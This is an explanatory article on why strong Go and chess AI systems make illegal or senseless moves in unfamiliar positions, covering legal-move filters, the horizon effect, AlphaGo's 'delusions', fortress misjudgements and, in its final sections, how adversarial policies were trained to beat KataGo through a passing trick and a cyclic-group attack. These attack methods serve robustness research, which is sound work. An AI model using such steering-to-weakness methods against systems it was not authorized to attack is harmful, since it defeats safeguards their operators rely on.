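# Illegal and senseless moves by strong Go and chess AI systems outside their training distributions

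## How Go and chess programs choose a move, and where the rules are kept

Computer programs have played chess and Go better than any human for years, yet some still make moves that a beginner would take back. An illegal move is one that the rules forbid in the current position, such as sliding a rook through another piece. A senseless move is legal but gives away the game, or some pieces or stones, for nothing, and a club player would see the mistake. Many illegal and senseless moves occur in positions that differ from those the system learned from. The training distribution is the range of positions or games in the training data, together with how often each kind occurred. An out-of-distribution position is one that appeared rarely or never in that data.

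An engine is a program built to play one game or a few, usually by searching ahead. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) introduced KataGo, an open-source Go engine. Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine of similar design that volunteers train. A language model is a sequence model, a neural network trained to predict the next item in a sequence, and it plays chess by writing moves as text. Both engines and language models can play senseless moves, but only language models can play illegal ones, because an engine has the rules in its code.

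### The rules of Go

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the empty points of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones never move. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group captures it and takes it off the board. *The game of Go* (Tromp, 2014) lists ten rules that Tromp and Bill Taylor worked out, and Go programs commonly play by them or by a close variant. Under these rules, a player who places a stone first removes enemy groups that have no liberties, then removes any of their own groups that have none.

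That order makes some groups impossible to capture. An eye is an empty point that a group surrounds. An enemy stone played in an eye has no liberties, so it can stay only if it fills the group's last liberty, because the group is then removed first. A group with one eye can be captured once the opponent has filled all its liberties outside the eye. A group with two separate eyes is safe, because the opponent cannot fill both in one turn. Players call such a group alive, and they call a group dead if its owner can no longer prevent its capture. They usually leave dead stones on the board until the end of the game.

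In some Go positions, the players could take turns capturing a single stone forever. The ko rule prevents this by banning the immediate recapture. Superko extends the ban to any move that recreates an earlier whole-board position. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) distinguishes positional superko, which compares only the stones, from situational superko, which also compares whose turn it is. Many rule sets also forbid suicide, a move that removes the player's own stones. Tromp notes that where suicide is legal, only superko can make a play on an empty point illegal. The rules of Go therefore forbid few moves and allow many senseless ones.

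A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Area scoring then gives each player one point for each of their stones on the board and for each empty point from which paths of empty points lead only to their stones. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, note that human players first agree which stones are dead and remove them, whereas KataGo's rules score the board automatically. Under automatic scoring, one dead black stone inside a large white area gives the empty points around it a path to Black, so White scores nothing for them. A program that passes too early can therefore lose a game that two humans would have scored as a win for it.

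KataGo trains under Wu's version of the Tromp-Taylor rules, which makes an exception so that players don't have to capture dead stones inside territory enclosed by pass-alive groups. KataGo's rules page defines a group as pass-alive if the opponent could not capture it even with an unbroken run of moves. The exception does not cover territory that is safe in practice but fails this strict test.

### The rules of chess

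There are more ways to make an illegal move in chess than in Go. The *Laws of Chess* (FIDE, 2022), published by the international chess federation, sets out the rules, and models tend to make mistakes with those on check, pins, castling and promotion.

A king under attack is in check, and players may not make a move that leaves or puts their own king in check. A knight that stands between its king and an enemy rook is therefore pinned and cannot move at all, even to squares a knight could normally reach. Whether it can move depends on the positions of all three pieces, and the king and rook can be at opposite ends of the board.

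In castling, the king moves two squares towards a rook, and the rook lands on the square that the king has just crossed. A player cannot castle after moving the king, or with a rook that has already moved, even if the piece has returned to its starting square. Castling is also illegal while the king is in check, while an enemy piece attacks a square that the king must cross or land on, or while any piece stands between the king and the rook. A pawn that reaches the far rank must become a queen, rook, bishop or knight, regardless of which pieces have been captured, so a player can have three queens. Moving the pawn to the last rank without replacing it is illegal.

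To judge whether some moves are legal, a program needs the history of the game, or a summary of the parts that still matter, as well as the current position. In chess, castling is allowed only if neither the king nor the rook has moved, and a board with both on their home squares doesn't show whether they have. A pawn can capture *en passant* only immediately after an enemy pawn has advanced two squares. In Go, the superko rule forbids moves that recreate an earlier board position.

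People who know the rules of chess well still sometimes make illegal moves, usually because they overlook a check. Under FIDE's laws, the arbiter restores the position after a player's first illegal move and gives the opponent two extra minutes, and a second illegal move normally loses the game. A single illegal move is weak evidence that a player, human or AI, has not learned the rule.

### How an engine chooses

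*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) described AlphaZero, a DeepMind program whose method KataGo and Leela Chess Zero both follow.

The code first turns the position into a stack of grids, each the size of the board. In chess, one grid has a one wherever the player to move has a knight and a zero everywhere else. Other grids cover the remaining pieces, the seven previous positions, castling rights, repetitions and the number of moves without progress. AlphaZero uses 119 such grids for chess and 17 for Go. Wu gave KataGo's network more information, some of it already worked out from the rules. Its 18 grids mark the stones, the last five moves, stones with one, two or three liberties, and points where ko or superko makes a move illegal. A separate list of numbers encodes which rules are in force.

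A neural network turns this input into two outputs, a policy and a value. The policy gives each conceivable move a probability, which serves as a first guess at how good the move is. The value is an estimate of who is winning, which in AlphaZero ranges from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The parts that produce these outputs are called the policy network and the value network, and in AlphaZero and KataGo they share most of their layers. The policy covers far more than the legal moves. AlphaZero's chess policy has 4,672 entries, one for each combination of a square and a way of moving off it, while a typical position allows about 30 legal moves.

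Code must therefore discard the rest, and this is the job of the legal-move filter. Silver and colleagues set the probability of every illegal move to zero and rescale the others so that they add up to one:

filtered probability of a move = its raw probability ÷ the sum of the raw probabilities of all legal moves

Suppose the network puts 0.5 on an illegal move and 0.3 and 0.2 on two legal ones. The filter removes the illegal move and divides the other two probabilities by their sum, 0.5, which gives 0.6 and 0.4. Someone who sees only the moves played can't tell that the network gave its highest probability to an illegal move. The filter hides this error without changing what the network learned. It can also replace an illegal move with a senseless one. If the network puts 0.98 on an illegal move, the filter scales up the small probabilities that remain, and the engine may play a legal move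 that the network had given almost no probability.

If the filter also operates during training, training does not penalize the network for assigning probability to illegal moves, so nothing trains it to avoid them. Because the filter removes illegal moves, an engine's perfect record of legal play is not evidence that its network has learned the rules.

Next comes tree search, in which the engine looks ahead through possible continuations. The search grows a tree one position at a time. Each pass starts from the current position, walks down through moves already in the tree and adds a new position at the end, which the network then evaluates. Each such step of the search is a visit. At every fork the walk takes the move with the highest score, which Wu gives for KataGo as:

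score = V + 1.1 × P × √N ÷ (1 + n)

V is the average value of the positions examined so far after that move, P is the move's policy probability, n is the number of search visits the move has had, and N is the total for all the alternatives. At the opponent's turns, V is measured from the opponent's side. The first term favours moves that have turned out well in the search. The second favours moves that the policy rates highly and the search has barely tried. When the search has used all its visits, the engine plays the most visited move, or something close to it.

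The policy thus directs the search, and a poor policy can keep the search from examining a good move for a long time. Suppose the policy gives one move a probability of 0.9 and another 0.001, and every position the search examines is rated equally good. With Wu's published constants, which include a penalty for untried moves, the unlikely move gets its first visit only after more than 30,000 passes through the original position. Wu tested KataGo at 1,600 visits per move, and at that setting the engine would never examine the unlikely move, even if it were the opponent's winning reply.

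Search still improves play a great deal. Wang and colleagues estimate that the strongest KataGo network of 2022 plays like a top-100 European player without search, and is much stronger than the best humans with 4,096 visits per move. Silver and colleagues argue that averaging over many positions lets the value network's errors cancel out. This works when some evaluations are too high and others are too low. If the network overrates a whole kind of position, all the evaluations in that part of the tree are too high, and averaging them doesn't correct the error.

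Throughout the search, ordinary code applies the rules. It generates the legal moves, works out the position after each one, detects the end of the game and counts the score. Older chess engines also used ordinary code for the rules, although they chose moves differently. The version of Stockfish that AlphaZero beat in 2017 had a handwritten evaluation function and examined about 70 million positions a second, compared with AlphaZero's 80,000.

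The networks learn through self-play, that is, from games the system plays against itself, starting from random moves. Training adjusts the network to reduce an error that Silver and colleagues write, leaving aside a term that keeps its parameters small, as:

(z − v)² − π · log p

Here z is the result of the game and v is the value network's forecast of it, while π is the share of visits that the search gave each move and p is the policy network's probabilities. Training moves v towards the actual results and p towards the choices of the search. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess this way, and KataGo's main run in 2019 produced 4.2 million games of Go. In both cases, the program played only against itself. If neither side ever builds a certain shape, that shape is absent from the training distribution, and no result corrects the network's judgement of it.

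### How a language model chooses

A language model has none of this machinery around it. Software splits the input text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. The network outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. A chess move such as "Nf3" (knight to f3) may take one token or several. Nothing in this loop treats a chess move differently from other text, so the model can write a move that illegally moves a pinned piece, a move for a bishop captured ten turns ago, or something that is not a move.

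A separate program can check each move and have the model choose again if it is illegal, or can block tokens that lead to no legal move. Without such a filter, whatever the model has learned about the rules is stored in the network's weights, the numbers adjusted during training, and the chance of an illegal move depends on the probabilities the model assigns and how the software selects tokens. If a model assigns a total probability of 0.99 to legal moves, drawing moves at random according to its probabilities will break the rules about once in a hundred draws, but always taking the most probable move will never break them as long as that move is legal.

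Some chess models fall between the two designs. In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a network with 270 million parameters to copy the moves that Stockfish rated best. Like an engine's policy network, it has one output for each possible move, so it cannot produce gibberish. It does no search, and the researchers let it choose illegal moves so that they could measure whether it had learned the rules.

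Experimenters can give a model the position in two ways. A move list contains all the moves played so far, for instance "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3". A board description states where the pieces stand, usually as a FEN string. For the start of a game, that string is:

`rnbqkbnr/pppppppp/8/8/8/8/PPPPPPPP/RNBQKBNR w KQkq - 0 1`

Lowercase letters stand for black pieces, capitals for white ones, and digits for runs of empty squares. The rest shows that White is to move, both sides may still castle either way, and no *en passant* capture is available. The last two numbers are move counts.

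Whether a chess model is given a list of moves or a description of the board affects what we can infer from an illegal move. With a move list, the model has to work out the position itself, so an illegal move may mean that it lost track of a piece or that it tracked the board correctly but misapplied a rule. A board description gives the position and castling rights directly, but the model still has to decode the string, so an error may come from misreading the string rather than from misapplying the rules of chess.

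### Illegal moves against senseless ones

A few lines of code can check whether a move is legal. Judging whether a move is senseless takes more care, because strong engines often play moves that look absurd but turn out well. A move is senseless if it clearly loses something and gains nothing. Examples are leaving a chess queen where a pawn can take it, with no threat in return, and filling one of the two eyes that keep a large Go group alive.

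Illegal moves by an unfiltered system are evidence of whether it represents the rules and the board, while senseless moves are more evidence of whether it can tell a good position from a bad one. Some moves are relevant to both questions. Tseng and colleagues found positions in which KataGo gave away two stones and superko then barred it from taking one back. KataGo's code made the forbidden recapture impossible, and one of its input grids marked such points as illegal, but neither stopped it from playing the legal move that led to this situation. Misreading superko doesn't fully explain that move, because giving the stones away would have gained KataGo nothing even without the rule, according to Tseng and colleagues.

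### Three ways to leave the training distribution

Rare positions, such as one with three white queens, can arise from the normal start under the normal rules but seldom do. Mészáros and colleagues removed from their training data every board where a player had more pieces of one kind than at the start, or two bishops on squares of the same colour. This removed about 2.5 million of the 528 million boards, and they then tested the model on boards of these types. The rules for moving a queen do not change when a third one appears, so a model that has learned them in general form should handle these boards.

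Some tests go further and change the starting setup or the rules. Chess960 shuffles the pieces behind the pawns before play begins. In the variant called Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing them all. Mészáros and colleagues also built boards with up to fifteen white knights, although promotions allow a side at most ten in a real game. A poor result on a changed game is harder to interpret, because the system may have learned the standard game thoroughly and applied its habits from that game. Whether a change is new to a system also depends on its training data. Wu trained KataGo on boards from 9 to 19 lines wide and under several versions of the ko and suicide rules, so a 13-by-13 board is familiar to it.

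Positions that an opponent has searched for can occur in a standard game under standard rules. They are unusual because the opponent reaches them on purpose. An adversary is a program trained to beat one particular system, called its victim. It needs no special powers, and the one Wang and colleagues used to beat KataGo could only place stones or pass. Ordinary testing measures a system's average performance, and a weakness that appears once in a million ordinary games will hardly affect it, but an opponent who can steer towards that weakness can exploit it in game after game.

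### From errors per move to errors per game

Researchers often report the share of a model's moves that are legal. The figures sound better than they are, because a game contains many moves. If each move has the same probability p of being illegal, and errors are independent of one another, the chance of at least one illegal move in n moves is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 99.75% of a model's moves are legal, it has about a 14% chance of making at least one illegal move in a game where it plays 60 moves. Raising the legal rate to 99.98%, an increase of less than a quarter of a percentage point, lowers that chance to about 1.2%.

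Neither assumption holds in practice. The error rate varies with the position. The model of Mészáros and colleagues chose legal moves in 100% of ordinary test positions, 97.2% of those with extra promoted pieces and 90.2% of those crowded with knights and rooks. Errors also come in runs. A game that has reached a strange position tends to stay strange, and if a model working from a move list misplaces a bishop, it may go on misplacing it.

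Clustered errors can change the result considerably. Suppose a model makes no illegal moves in 19 games out of 20, but 5% of its moves are illegal in the remaining game. Its average legality is again 99.75%, but only about 5% of its games contain an illegal move, rather than 14%, because the errors are concentrated in the same few games. If an opponent can bring about that kind of game every time, the share of games with an illegal move rises to about 95%. The model's average legality against that opponent is only 95%, but a test on the original mix of games would still give 99.75%. This is one reason some researchers instead ask for soundness, which means never choosing an illegal move after any legal sequence of moves.

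## Senseless moves by engines before anyone trained attackers, 1973 to 2022

Chess programs gave away pieces for nothing long before they used neural networks. Hans Berliner (1973), in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*, called one cause of this the horizon effect. Programs looked ahead a fixed number of half-moves (single turns by one player), then scored the final position with a formula that mostly counted material. That count is misleading if a queen is about to be captured, so most programs played out the available captures before scoring, a step called quiescence search. A danger that appeared in neither the main search nor these captures did not affect the choice of move.

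*Chess as Problem Solving* (Berliner, 1974) gives an example that *Darkness on the Horizon (1)* (Friedel, 2020) retells in modern notation. A black pawn on b5 attacks White's bishop on a4. The bishop can retreat to b3, but Black's c-pawn then advances to c4 and traps it, so White will lose the bishop. A search three half-moves deep finds this loss after 1. Bb3 c4 because the captures it tries at the end include taking the bishop.

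The search then tries 1. e5, a pawn move that attacks Black's knight. If Black takes the bishop, White takes the knight, so Black does better to take the pawn, and White replies 2. Bb3. After these three half-moves the program examines only captures, so it does not consider the advance to c4. It therefore scores the line as losing a pawn but saving the bishop, and plays 1. e5.

After Black takes the pawn, the bishop is in the same trouble, and the next search finds another diversion. White gives up a rook for a bishop with 2. Rxd7 Nxd7 and only then retreats with 3. Bb3. Berliner had seen programs continue like this for five or six moves and go from well ahead to hopelessly behind. The programs followed the rules and counted material correctly, but their searches ended one move too early.

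One remedy from the 1960s extended the most promising line by two half-moves to check that the gain was still there. This exposed threats that took one move to carry out, but not slower ones. Berliner argued that searching deeper would only move the horizon. Extra depth has nevertheless made the old examples easy for engines. Friedel shows a position, first published in 1983, in which Black wins by accepting the loss of a rook. Many programs of that time gave up four pawns in a row to delay the loss, and only drew. By 2020, engines found a forced checkmate in this position within a second or two.

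Friedel also exploited the effect in another position, against a commercial chess computer set to a low level. White could take a knight immediately but would then lose to Black's pawns, so Friedel moved his king away from the knight instead. The computer could have won by ignoring the knight, but it gave up its pawns one after another to postpone the capture, and the game was drawn.

### AlphaGo's fourth game

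AlphaGo, DeepMind's predecessor to AlphaZero, had a similar design but learned from human games before it played against itself. In March 2016 it won the first three games of a five-game match in Seoul against Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world titles.

According to Hassabis's match log, *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016), AlphaGo was also doing well in the fourth game. Lee, playing White, then wedged a stone between two black ones at move 78. AlphaGo answered with a mistake at move 79 and resigned after move 180. WGBH's *After three losses master Go player scores a win against computer* (2016) reported tweets by Hassabis, who led DeepMind, saying that the value network gave AlphaGo about a 70% chance of winning at move 79 and that this estimate fell sharply only at move 87. AlphaGo therefore chose four moves in a row using a badly wrong estimate.

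Chris Garlock reported in the *American Go E-Journal* that Michael Redmond, a professional of the highest rank, later concluded that Lee's move did not work against the best reply. On that reading, a good reply was available, and AlphaGo lost because it misjudged the position. *Where does AlphaGo go now?* (Hurley, 2025) recounts that the team spent the next day looking for a bug and found none. AlphaGo had not predicted Lee's sequence, perhaps because its policy network gave the key move too little probability for the search to examine it properly.

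After its estimated chance of winning fell, AlphaGo played a string of moves that looked senseless. This was partly because DeepMind had given it the goal of maximising its chance of winning, regardless of the margin. Mile Gu of Nanyang Technological University, quoted by 9to5Google during the match, explained that when every reasonable move has a low chance of winning, the program turns to moves that would reverse the game unless the opponent finds the one correct answer.

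Suppose a program is eight points behind near the end of a game. A sound move gains two points but leaves only a 1% chance of winning. A crude threat wins by twelve points if the opponent ignores it, and leaves the program ten points behind if the opponent answers. If the search gives the threat a 3% chance of success, the two goals lead to different choices:

| Move | Estimated chance of winning | Average final score |
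| --- | --- | --- |
| Sound move | 1% | about −6 |
| Crude threat | 3% | 0.03 × 12 − 0.97 × 10 = −9.3 |

A program that maximises its chance of winning makes the threat, where one that maximises its score would play the sound move. The true chance of winning against a professional is close to zero, because the answer to the threat is obvious. The program's estimate can still be 3% because its search spends some visits on replies that no professional would play. When the threat fails, the program is further behind, and sound moves look even less promising.

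A program that applies the rules correctly and correctly evaluates its position as losing can still make such moves, since a loss by ten points is no worse for it than a loss by six. But some players pointed out that AlphaGo also used up its own ko threats, forcing moves that a player saves for a fight over a ko. Wasting them makes a comeback less likely, so these moves were poor even when judged only by AlphaGo's chance of winning.

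### "Delusions" and the attempt to remove them

David Silver, AlphaGo's lead researcher, later said in an interview for the Lex Fridman Podcast, *David Silver*, that the team had known about such failures before the match. In about one game in five, he said, AlphaGo developed what the team called a delusion, a gap in its knowledge that made it misread a position for tens of moves. Silver had predicted a 4–1 result based on that figure. The team knew roughly how often delusions occurred but not where they would appear. In a statement after the fourth game, which beSUCCESS published, Silver said that weaknesses were hard to find through internal evaluations alone and that a strong player might push AlphaGo into one.

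People could not reliably spot a delusion by watching AlphaGo play, either. Commentators thought its 37th move in the second game was a mistake, but the stone later proved decisive. During the fifth game, even the developers were convinced that AlphaGo was misjudging the position again. They realised only in the last few moves that its forecast of a win had been right.

By June 2016, AlphaGo reportedly no longer made this error. *AlphaGo "Bug" Is Fixed*, a Go forum post by wineandgolover, gives a second-hand account of a talk in Leiden in which Aja Huang, a member of the team, said that the then-current version found the correct reply when given the same position. The forum's notes on the talk list a horizon effect in the search and a shortage of similar positions in training as possible causes. Whichever cause is right, a correct reply in one famous position is weak evidence about other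 positions.

Silver's general remedy was more reinforcement learning, or training on the results of a system's own play. DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero entirely this way, starting from random play and using no human games. It beat an earlier AlphaGo by 100 games to 0. This is strong evidence that it played better in general, but an opponent that learned in a similar way may never reach the positions that Zero misjudges.

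### What Go networks misread

Later Go networks had persistent errors, some of them in tactics that beginners learn. Wang and colleagues listed these errors, drawing largely on discussions with David Wu, KataGo's creator.

A ladder begins when an attacker reduces a stone to one liberty. The defender extends, which gives the stones two liberties, and the attacker takes one away. The same shape reappears one step further along the diagonal. The chase usually continues until it reaches either a stone already in its path or the edge of the board, where the attacker captures all the fleeing stones. If the stone in its path belongs to the defender, the fleeing stones escape and the attacker is left badly overextended.

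In a Go ladder, each player has only one sensible move at each step, so a human can trace the path by eye. This is harder for a network because the outcome may depend on one stone at the other end of the board, dozens of moves away. According to Wang and colleagues, many Go engines misjudged ladders, most often early in training or with little search, but sometimes even with thousands of visits per move. A defender who keeps running in a losing ladder loses an extra stone with each step, much as Berliner's programs added a pawn and then a rook to their losses.

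Engines also sometimes missed that either player could capture a very large group on the next move. The known cases involved slightly unusual positions, but an intermediate player would have judged them correctly. To count the liberties of such a group, a network has to combine information from across the whole group, and groups that wind across half the board are uncommon in training.

To fix both problems, Wu wrote ordinary code that reads ladders and counts liberties, and fed the results to KataGo's network as extra input. This made KataGo stronger, but it also means its good play in ladders does not show that self-play taught the network to read them. For certain very complicated openings, in which a player must find unusual moves to avoid a disadvantage, Wu added a large collection of variations to the training games. Like the other repairs, this required someone to know about the weakness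 first.

The two-headed dragon is a rarer shape and an exception to the rule of thumb that players shouldn't rely on false eyes. A false eye looks like an eye, but some of the stones around it are connected to the rest of their group only through that empty point, so the opponent can threaten them and force the owner to fill it. If the group forms a ring, however, those stones are also connected around the other side of the ring, and two false eyes can keep the whole group alive. Wu later hand-picked training positions with ring-shaped groups, and Wang and colleagues quote his explanation that some differed only in their number of "false" eyes that were actually real. These ring-shaped groups, called cyclic groups, became the main target of the attacks on KataGo.

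Wang and colleagues also built an artificial position that is easy for a person but hard for KataGo. Black has several separate columns of stones and wins by joining them, which traps a large white group. If White plays between two columns, Black must join those two immediately. If White plays elsewhere, Black can join any pair. When KataGo played both sides, Black lost 40% of the games. Wang and colleagues suggest that KataGo has trouble following the plan without making a single mistake. If Black had to get ten replies right, an error rate of 5% per reply would be enough to lose 40% of games, so KataGo could lose this often even if it found the right move nearly every time.

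### Fortresses and Penrose positions in chess

In chess, some of the most stubborn misjudgements concern fortresses, positions in which one side has far less material but the other has no way to break through. The mathematician Roger Penrose proposed an extreme example:

`8/p7/kpP5/qrp1b3/rpP2b2/pP4b1/P3K3/8 w - - 0 1`

White has a king and four pawns. Black has a queen, two rooks, three bishops and five pawns, but the queen and rooks are stuck behind the pawns, and all three bishops move on dark squares. White draws by keeping the king on light squares and leaving the pawns where they are. The blocked position is also unusual, because Black can have three bishops on one colour only after promoting pawns.

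In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) assembled 53 such positions, including fortresses and variants of two Penrose puzzles. They called this the Penrose set. Programs had to estimate each result on a scale where a loss is 0, a draw 0.5 and a win 1, and an estimate within 0.25 of the true result counted as correct. The researchers compared a retrained AlphaZero with Stockfish and with Crystal, a version of Stockfish with code to detect fortresses. Stockfish and Crystal searched each position for two minutes in the short search and twenty in the long one, while AlphaZero used one million and 100 million visits respectively.

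| Program | Penrose set, short search | Penrose set, long search | Hard Lichess puzzles, long search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaZero | 40.9% | 45.3% | 93.7% |
| Stockfish 8 | 30.4% | 32.2% | 99.7% |
| Stockfish 15 | 42.3% | 56.6% | 99.9% |
| Crystal 4.1 | 54.5% | 58.5% | 99.9% |

The puzzles from Lichess, a chess website, favour Stockfish because the site had used it to check their solutions, but the gap between the two kinds of position is large for every program. A hundred times more search raised AlphaZero's score on the Penrose set by less than five percentage points. In a true fortress, looking further ahead mostly turns up more positions of the same kind, which the value network is likely to misjudge in the same way.

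To find out why the positions were hard, Zahavy and colleagues trained AlphaZero in a smaller, faster set-up. It judged only 3.6% of the Penrose set correctly with a million visits. When they started half of its self-play games from puzzle positions, without telling it the solutions, its score rose to 96.2%. The network could therefore represent the right judgement but had not learned it from ordinary self-play.

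A system can do well on positions it has trained on without learning any general idea, so the researchers also tested AlphaZero on positions held out of its training. It scored 88.2% on 17 unseen positions when its training included other variants of the same puzzles. When training left out the original Penrose position and all its variants, it scored 11.8% on them. What the network had learned about one fortress hardly carried over to another, whereas a chess player who understands why one fortress holds would expect to recognise the next.

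Comments on the individual positions suggest that Stockfish had a similar weakness. A web version, weaker than the full program, recognised the Penrose position as a draw when Black had one dark-squared bishop, but not when Black had two. The second bishop gives Black nothing useful to do and changes only the material count, which suggests that the evaluation depended on material and not on the blockade.

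The Penrose set tests evaluations, and a wrong evaluation need not lead to a senseless move. An engine that wrongly evaluates a fortress as winning may shuffle its pieces until the game is drawn, which does not hurt its result. But it risks losing if it tries to force a win. Zahavy and colleagues recount how the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura beat Rybka, then the top engine, in 2008. Nakamura closed the position and offered sacrifices, and Rybka lost by playing for a win that was not available.

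Leela Chess Zero had similar trouble in a 2021 study by the grandmaster Hedinn Steingrimsson, which Zahavy and colleagues summarise. Its best network failed to solve every fortress even with a million visits. Sometimes the search had barely explored the correct move, and sometimes it chose that move while still misjudging the position. Newer versions of both engines are stronger than those of 2021 and 2022 and may judge more of these positions correctly.

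### Searching for weaknesses automatically

Nakamura, Lee and the collectors of chess puzzles found weaknesses by skill and patience. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, turned the search over to a learning program. Exploitability measures how badly a fixed player can do against the opponent best suited to beat it:

exploitability = average payoff of the best possible opponent − that opponent's payoff if both sides played perfectly

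Computing exactly how well the best possible opponent would do against a fixed player requires searching the whole game tree, which is impossible for Go. The DeepMind team instead trained an opponent against the fixed player, using reinforcement learning and search, and measured how well it did. In small games, where the exact answer is known, their estimates converged to it. In large games the method gives a lower bound, because training may not have found the best opponent.

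The team's target in Go was a version of AlphaZero. Wang and colleagues report that the trained opponent won 90% of games when AlphaZero played without search, and 65% when AlphaZero used 800 visits per move. If a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, and the players share the colours equally, perfect play on both sides averages zero, so a 65% win rate means an exploitability of at least 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30. Wang and colleagues estimate that AlphaZero with 800 visits was at least as strong as a top-200 professional. We can't tell from the win rates alone whether AlphaZero was making senseless moves or had met a player that was better overall. A trained opponent that beats AlphaZero but loses to much weaker players would be clearer evidence of a specific flaw.

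Lan and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, looked for misleading positions rather than misleading opponents. They added two carefully chosen moves to a Go position and checked that these barely changed the winning chances, using KataGo with 800 visits to estimate them. Wang and colleagues report that KataGo could then play badly with fewer than 50 visits. At that level of search, its judgement therefore depended on details that should not have mattered.

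Wang and colleagues object that the altered positions were unrealistic, because the move history in KataGo's input implied that the program had just chosen a seemingly poor move. An attacker who could dictate KataGo's moves would also have much easier ways to win, such as making it resign.

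## The attack that beat KataGo, 2022 to 2023

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues set out to beat KataGo in games played from an empty board. The first version described one attack, which worked only when KataGo searched very little. They later added a second attack that beat KataGo at settings far above human strength, and published both in July 2023 under the paper's present title.

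### Training against a frozen opponent

The attackers could show KataGo's network any position and read its output, but they did not use its weights. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023), a plain-language account by members of the same team, points out that anyone can query a publicly available Go program in this way. KataGo's weights also stayed fixed throughout the attack, so it did not learn from its defeats. The weights of a downloaded or purchased program are usually fixed too.

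The adversary was a network of 6 blocks of layers that started with random weights. The largest KataGo network it trained against had 40 blocks. Its training resembled KataGo's, except that it played every game against KataGo instead of itself. It learned only from its own turns, because learning from KataGo's would have taught it to imitate KataGo.

A random player loses every game to a strong KataGo, so it has no wins to learn from. The researchers therefore started the adversary against an early, weak KataGo network and moved it to a later one whenever the adversary's win rate passed a threshold. In the second attack, once the adversary could beat the strongest network without search, they also gradually increased KataGo's visits per move, up to 131,072.

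The adversary's tree search drew KataGo's replies from KataGo's own policy network, whereas an ordinary search uses the searcher's network to guess the opponent's best reply. Suppose a move loses if KataGo captures some stones but wins if KataGo passes, and KataGo's policy gives the pass a probability of 0.7. An ordinary search would settle on the capture and reject the move. The adversary's search would sample the pass about 70% of the time and therefore estimate the move's chance of winning at about 70%.

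This is an exact model of KataGo without search, but it underestimates KataGo when it searches. The researchers also tried a version that ran KataGo's full search at each of KataGo's turns in the tree. This version predicts KataGo much better but multiplies the computation required. An adversary with 600 visits facing a KataGo with 4,096 would need up to about 2.5 million evaluations for a single move.

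Wang and colleagues needed to tell whether their adversary won by exploiting a specific flaw in KataGo or by being a stronger player. They tracked how much computing power they used to train the adversary and checked whether weak human players could beat it.

### The passing attack

The first adversary takes one corner of the board and leaves KataGo almost everything else. It then scatters a few easily captured stones in KataGo's area and passes. KataGo passes too, and the game ends. Automatic scoring leaves the scattered stones in place, so KataGo's empty territory doesn't count and the adversary wins with its corner.

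This adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo's strongest rated network at the time, which played without search. Training the adversary took the equivalent of about 20 days on a single V100, a processor widely used for such training, or 0.13% of the computation used to train the KataGo network.

In 247 of 250 games examined more closely, KataGo passed and lost. After its last move in each game, its value network estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% and forecast a win by about 135 points on average. One move later, it lost by an average of 86 points. The adversary's much smaller network forecast the results of these games almost perfectly, so a neural network can learn to evaluate such positions. Wang and colleagues conjecture that KataGo's network had not learned to do so because the positions were so unlike those in its self-play games.

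Even a program that played random legal moves could exploit the weakness. It won every game against an older KataGo network that also played without search.

A little search was enough to stop the attack. With 8 visits per move, KataGo lost 15% of games to the standard adversary. An adversary that simulated KataGo's search won 88% of games at 8 visits but only 8% at 16. The first version of the paper had reported a 54% win rate against 64 visits, but the researchers later repeated the tests with settings closer to ordinary matches, and the attack failed at much lower visit counts. Search helps because once it tries two passes in a row, ordinary code counts the score in place of the value network's estimate.

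### The argument over the scoring rule

Many Go players thought the result was a trick. Several of them pointed out in a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, that KataGo would have won under human scoring. One commenter thought KataGo deserved praise for playing the game its users care about.

A more specific objection was that KataGo had trained under more lenient rules than those used to judge it. KataGo would have lost the published games under its training rules too, because their exception for dead stones applies only inside pass-alive territory, and KataGo's territory did not qualify. A commenter who had raised the objection withdrew it after checking the definition.

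One of the paper's authors replied in the same discussion that the attack used the rules KataGo had trained on. KataGo was set to play by those rules, and Wang and colleagues had switched off optional settings that make it pass more readily to suit human opponents.

Other commenters accepted this but thought the flaw unimportant. They argued that a policy network is meant to suggest moves for the search to check, and that hardly anyone runs KataGo with so few visits. Wu reported that he could not get KataGo to make the losing pass when it used even a tiny amount of search. This is a good reason not to worry about the passing attack in practice, but the network's estimate of who was winning was still wrong, even though its input included the scoring rules.

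The researchers then removed the disputed behaviour by changing KataGo's code so that it could not pass while it had any legal move outside its own pass-alive territory. The passing adversary lost all 1,000 games against this patched version.

The patch created a new weakness. In a seki, a standoff between groups, whoever plays first loses stones, so neither player should move there. The researchers show a position in which ordinary KataGo passes and wins by 8.5 points. The patched version has to move, plays into the seki and loses by 25.5. One adversary, which they had started from an early KataGo network, learned to set up such positions. The main adversary used a different attack, which also worked without the patch.

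### How a cyclic game goes

The second attack produces a ring-shaped, or cyclic, group and then captures it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, goes through a typical game in *Game analysis*, on the project's website. The patched KataGo plays Black with 1,600 visits per move, and the adversary plays White.

White's opening is poor. By move 9, KataGo's estimated chance of winning is above 90%, and a strong human in its place would also have a large advantage. At move 20, White starts to build a small square group in one quarter of the board. By normal standards this group is dead. White plays most of its other stones near the edges, which leaves the centre to Black.

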